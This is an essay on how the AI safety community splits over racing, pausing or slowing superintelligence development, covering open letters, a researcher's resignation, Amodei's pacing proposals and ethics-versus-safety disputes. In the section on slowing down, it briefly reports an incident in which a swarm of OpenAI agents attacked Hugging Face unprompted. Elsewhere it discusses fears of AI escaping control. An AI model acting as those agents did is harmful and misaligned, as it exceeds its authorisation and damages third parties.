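Aaronson listed eight differences between Orthodox and Reform, whereas Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, drew the line on a single question. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), he wrote that people who call themselves part of that community had increasingly split over whether to race. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, for instance because of capitalism or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because it expects the race to end in extinction, tyranny or people losing control.

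Tegmark's main evidence was two public statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did many people who now want the three men's companies to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. Tegmark had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

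*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares these two statements with an earlier letter. The table adds one from 2026.

| | What the signers asked for | Heads of AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Only Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No restrictions, only that the world treat the risk as a priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others |
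| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it | None from the leading companies |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for developing ways to slow AI research | Amodei, among others |

The first row fits poorly with the idea that the community has *increasingly* split. In March 2023 nearly all the company heads declined to sign a letter calling for restrictions, and two months later they signed the extinction statement, which didn't call for any. So people already disagreed about restrictions when the statement came out, but its wording hid the disagreement.

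Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of belonging to Camp A, because people refuse for different reasons. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't been afraid for his career. One reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, accepted the condition about safety but not the one about public support, because the public had also opposed smallpox vaccines and seatbelts. Of the three, only Boaz Barak of OpenAI really argued against a ban. He replied to Tegmark that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or a way to tell work on it from other AI work, and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy.

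### Is it a false choice?

Several people replied that they belonged to neither camp, or to both. One was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand their position. They wanted to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

This position is coherent. Suppose the head of a fairly careful company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if every company races, 5% if they all slow down, and 22% if only her company stops, since the others are more reckless. She should want a treaty to slow everyone down, but keep developing AI until there is one. She would then share Camp B's goal while acting like Camp A. A poll of about 30 LessWrong readers suggests that many of them would accept her reasoning. They strongly supported pausing AI now if the whole world did it, but almost none supported a unilateral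 pause.

But a company head has a strong incentive to believe the 22%. If she is wrong and stopping would have lowered the risk, her reasoning has made things worse. One of Tegmark's defenders went further and called this middle group "fake", arguing that most people who claim to support both strategies end up helping the race. When challenged to name important members of the group, another reader pointed to Open Philanthropy, which had funded both technical safety research and work that might lead to international agreements. That is a fair example of a funder supporting both strategies, but it is harder for someone working at an AI company to do the same in their job.

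The replies also described positions that Tegmark had left out:

- Some people never want anyone to build superintelligence, while others only want to wait until it is safe. The campaign group Stop AI takes the first view. A supporter of a similar group, PauseAI, thought the two could postpone their argument, because both need a moratorium first.
- Some think that nobody can stop superintelligence *or* control it.
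- Some want companies to keep building it but spend a larger share of their money on safety.

Others disliked the title more than the contents, because asking people which side they are on may lead them to act as opposing sides. One reader pointed to climate change in the United States, where belief had become a matter of identity and people questioned the science more as the evidence for it grew. A defender of the post replied that they disliked polarisation too, but also disliked "all of my loved ones being killed".

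Tegmark identified a real disagreement, since someone has to decide whether companies should carry on under present conditions. But you can't infer much from a person's answer about what they would sign or where they would work, and the events of 2026 made this clearer.

### The letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. They warned that automated AI research might speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

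This wording let people sign for quite different reasons. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects statements from some of them. One OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". By one count, the signatories made up almost 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include many people who don't do research, so these percentages are a poor guide to researchers' opinions.

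Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, went through the letter clause by clause. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but doubted that the security measures and oversight the time was meant for could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Soares still called the letter progress. Like the extinction statement, it got broad agreement partly by leaving the hardest question open, though it calls for something much more definite.

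### The resignation

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to act as responsibly, which is almost exactly how Tegmark described Camp A.

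Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

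All three still worked there when they wrote this. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about how dangerous the work is and about the lack of a plan, yet one left and the other stayed. People usually defend staying by saying that someone careful should be involved in the work. That is hard to test because it depends on what the company would have done without them.

Coxon's departure had a precedent. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and two years later he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee of Anthropic. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, while Leike's had 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the public turning against data centres in the meantime, and notes that the size of an audience is not evidence that a warning is true.

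### Slowing down without stopping

Tegmark also claimed that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines. This described Amodei poorly by June 2026, when he called for mandatory tests of whether AI systems could escape control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei (2026) also called for a slowdown that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were so weak that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, so an extra year or two would now be worth a great deal. This extends Christiano's reasoning. If researchers learn mainly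 from real systems, the best time to slow down is when the systems are advanced enough to be informative but not yet too dangerous. That moment is hard to recognise, particularly if AI research is speeding up.

Amodei said he changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

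In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that builds AI. He has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that it can be built safely.

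Anthropic's measures are more modest than the proposed law. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. A company that waits longer than its rivals bears the disadvantage alone, which is the best argument for requiring the wait by law.

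On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, but companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase.

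This is surprisingly close to the statement that Altman hadn't signed a year earlier, since both make superintelligence depend on safety. But under the 2025 statement, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied, while Altman and Brockman think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", with checks along the way. Their approach leaves much more of the judgement about safety with the companies, at least until a government takes it over.

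Part of Tegmark's division survives, but it is now mostly between stopping and slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the best case that slowing down isn't enough. Amodei says that Anthropic sets an example that other companies follow, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the added speed, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Whether he is right depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind and how much its lead speeds up other companies. Amodei offers anecdotes about job candidates as evidence of the first, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

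The companies don't keep to fixed positions. Before releasing its Astra model in September, OpenAI paused some of its work because of safety problems, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. But OpenAI's pause was only partial, because it had also started training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

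### Who would the rules serve?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules in its own favour (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He also called the fear of AI "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He would rather let people sue companies for the harm their products do than have officials approve new models.

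Critics on the left have the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for a job there. Banks have on-site supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines.

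Karpf was writing about a voluntary scheme, and Amodei's November proposal would make it law, which answers part of the objection. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. But a law requiring what Anthropic already does would still cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic, so the charge of capture can be partly true even if the danger is real. Karpf doesn't conclude that there should be no rules, and the sensible response is to check who writes them and who pays the evaluators.

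### Ethics and safety

An older division runs between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, while people in AI safety mostly worry about losing control of future systems. The two fields overlap considerably, and many researchers work in both, but their best-known members have been rude about each other for years.

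Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, and critics on the ethics side often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors replied that it was full of fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds. They thought it left out workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that Gebru's concerns weren't as existentially serious as the prospect of machines taking over. The ethicists seem to have their priorities wrong to people who think everyone might die, while talk of extinction strikes the ethicists as a way of excusing companies from what they are already doing.

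Their practical demands have been closer than this suggests. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated content, and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. In 2021, Gebru had helped write a well-known paper on whether language models were getting too big, at about the time that researchers who feared extinction were making them bigger, partly to study safety.

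The 2023 extinction statement made experts look more united than they were. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, responded within two weeks as though all scientists agreed with it. They think the statement concealed two disagreements. The more visible one is about whether AGI would be a disaster or a blessing, and the other is about whether AI will transform society at all. They call people who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics". They argue that the two groups differ mainly in their views of how history and technology work, and much less in what they know about computers.

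This division puts both of Tegmark's camps on the same side. Amodei and Soares disagree about whether to build superintelligence, but both expect it to change everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will arrive the way either of them imagines. A politician who thinks of the debate as Camp A against Camp B will miss the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Fisher and Severini examined public arguments rather than polling people, so their work shows what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common each one is.

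Academics have tried several times to bring ethics and safety together. In 2019 the philosopher Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that near-term and long-term concerns are connected, since the rules and habits people adopt for today's AI will shape how they handle later systems. The next year, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. An algorithm that wrongly rejects people for mortgages is simple and already exists, but it could affect which families own homes two generations from now, so someone who studies it doesn't clearly belong to either side.

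Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more political approach in 2021, in which the two sides agree on policies without having to agree on the reasons for them. A doctor and a beekeeper, for example, might both want to ban a pesticide without caring much about each other's reasons. This approach looks promising for outside audits, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. It won't help where the two sides compete for the same research money, or with a ban on superintelligence, which makes little sense to anyone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

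### Allies who disagree about the future

People who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion sometimes want the same laws as people who expect one. In their joint statement with the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that governments should require more transparency from AI companies and learn to track what they are doing. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor think it very unlikely.

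Lawsuits have an even odder mix of supporters, who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is but agree that a company should pay for the damage it causes. Sacks wants to rely mainly on product liability. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in favour of holding the industry liable for the harm its products cause. Amodei's essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also supports liability, but only together with regulation.

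Torres, one of the fiercest critics of the AI safety movement, may be the best example. When a reader of Tegmark's post asked who believed that nobody should ever build superintelligence, another reader named Torres as the best-known person with that view. That view puts Torres at the far end of Tegmark's Camp B, beyond Yudkowsky, who would accept superintelligence if people first learned how to make it safe.

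People who agree about takeoff don't necessarily agree about policy, either. Soares and Amodei both fear that automated AI research could escape human control. Soares wants to stop before that happens, and Amodei wants to approach it slowly with inspectors present. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make the result safe and whether other countries would stop too.

### Does the word fit?

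"Schism" comes from church history. The eastern and western churches separated into two institutions, each with its own leaders and each denying the other's authority. The word also suggests that one issue divides everybody, although historians of real schisms usually find several.

The divide between AI ethics and AI safety comes closest to a schism in its institutions, because the two fields have largely separate conferences, funders and research centres. The institute Gebru founded in 2021, after Google forced her out, has little to do with safety organisations like MIRI. But the fields grew up separately rather than splitting from a single body, and they began to quarrel when the public started paying attention to both.

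The people Tegmark described once belonged to something like one community, but they haven't separated nearly as far as the sides in a church schism, where members are normally expected to choose. Campaigners for a ban have their own organisations, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, but they read the same forums as the researchers they criticise, and people cross over in both directions. Leike moved from one AI company to another, while Coxon left altogether, and his former colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs.

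There is plenty of hostility, but more of it comes from campaigners for a pause than from safety researchers at AI companies. Some campaigners think working at an AI company is indefensible, and a few doubt that the companies' safety researchers mean what they say. The researchers seldom reply in kind. Many agree that the danger is as serious as the campaigners claim, but argue that a pause wouldn't work or that other companies would ignore it. Hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety camps is more even, since some on each side think the other's main concern is a distraction.

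The clearest problem with the word "schism" is that it suggests people only need to pick a side on a single issue. They disagree about whether AI will transform society, how fast, whether anyone can make it safe, whether governments can stop it, and whether to trust the companies. Someone's answer to one of these questions only weakly predicts their answers to the others.

A vote on an actual ban could change that. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has been working on a bill to pause AI development. People who signed a letter asking for the *option* to slow down would have to say whether they wanted to use it. Coxon's former colleagues would find it much harder to agree with him and stay in their jobs.
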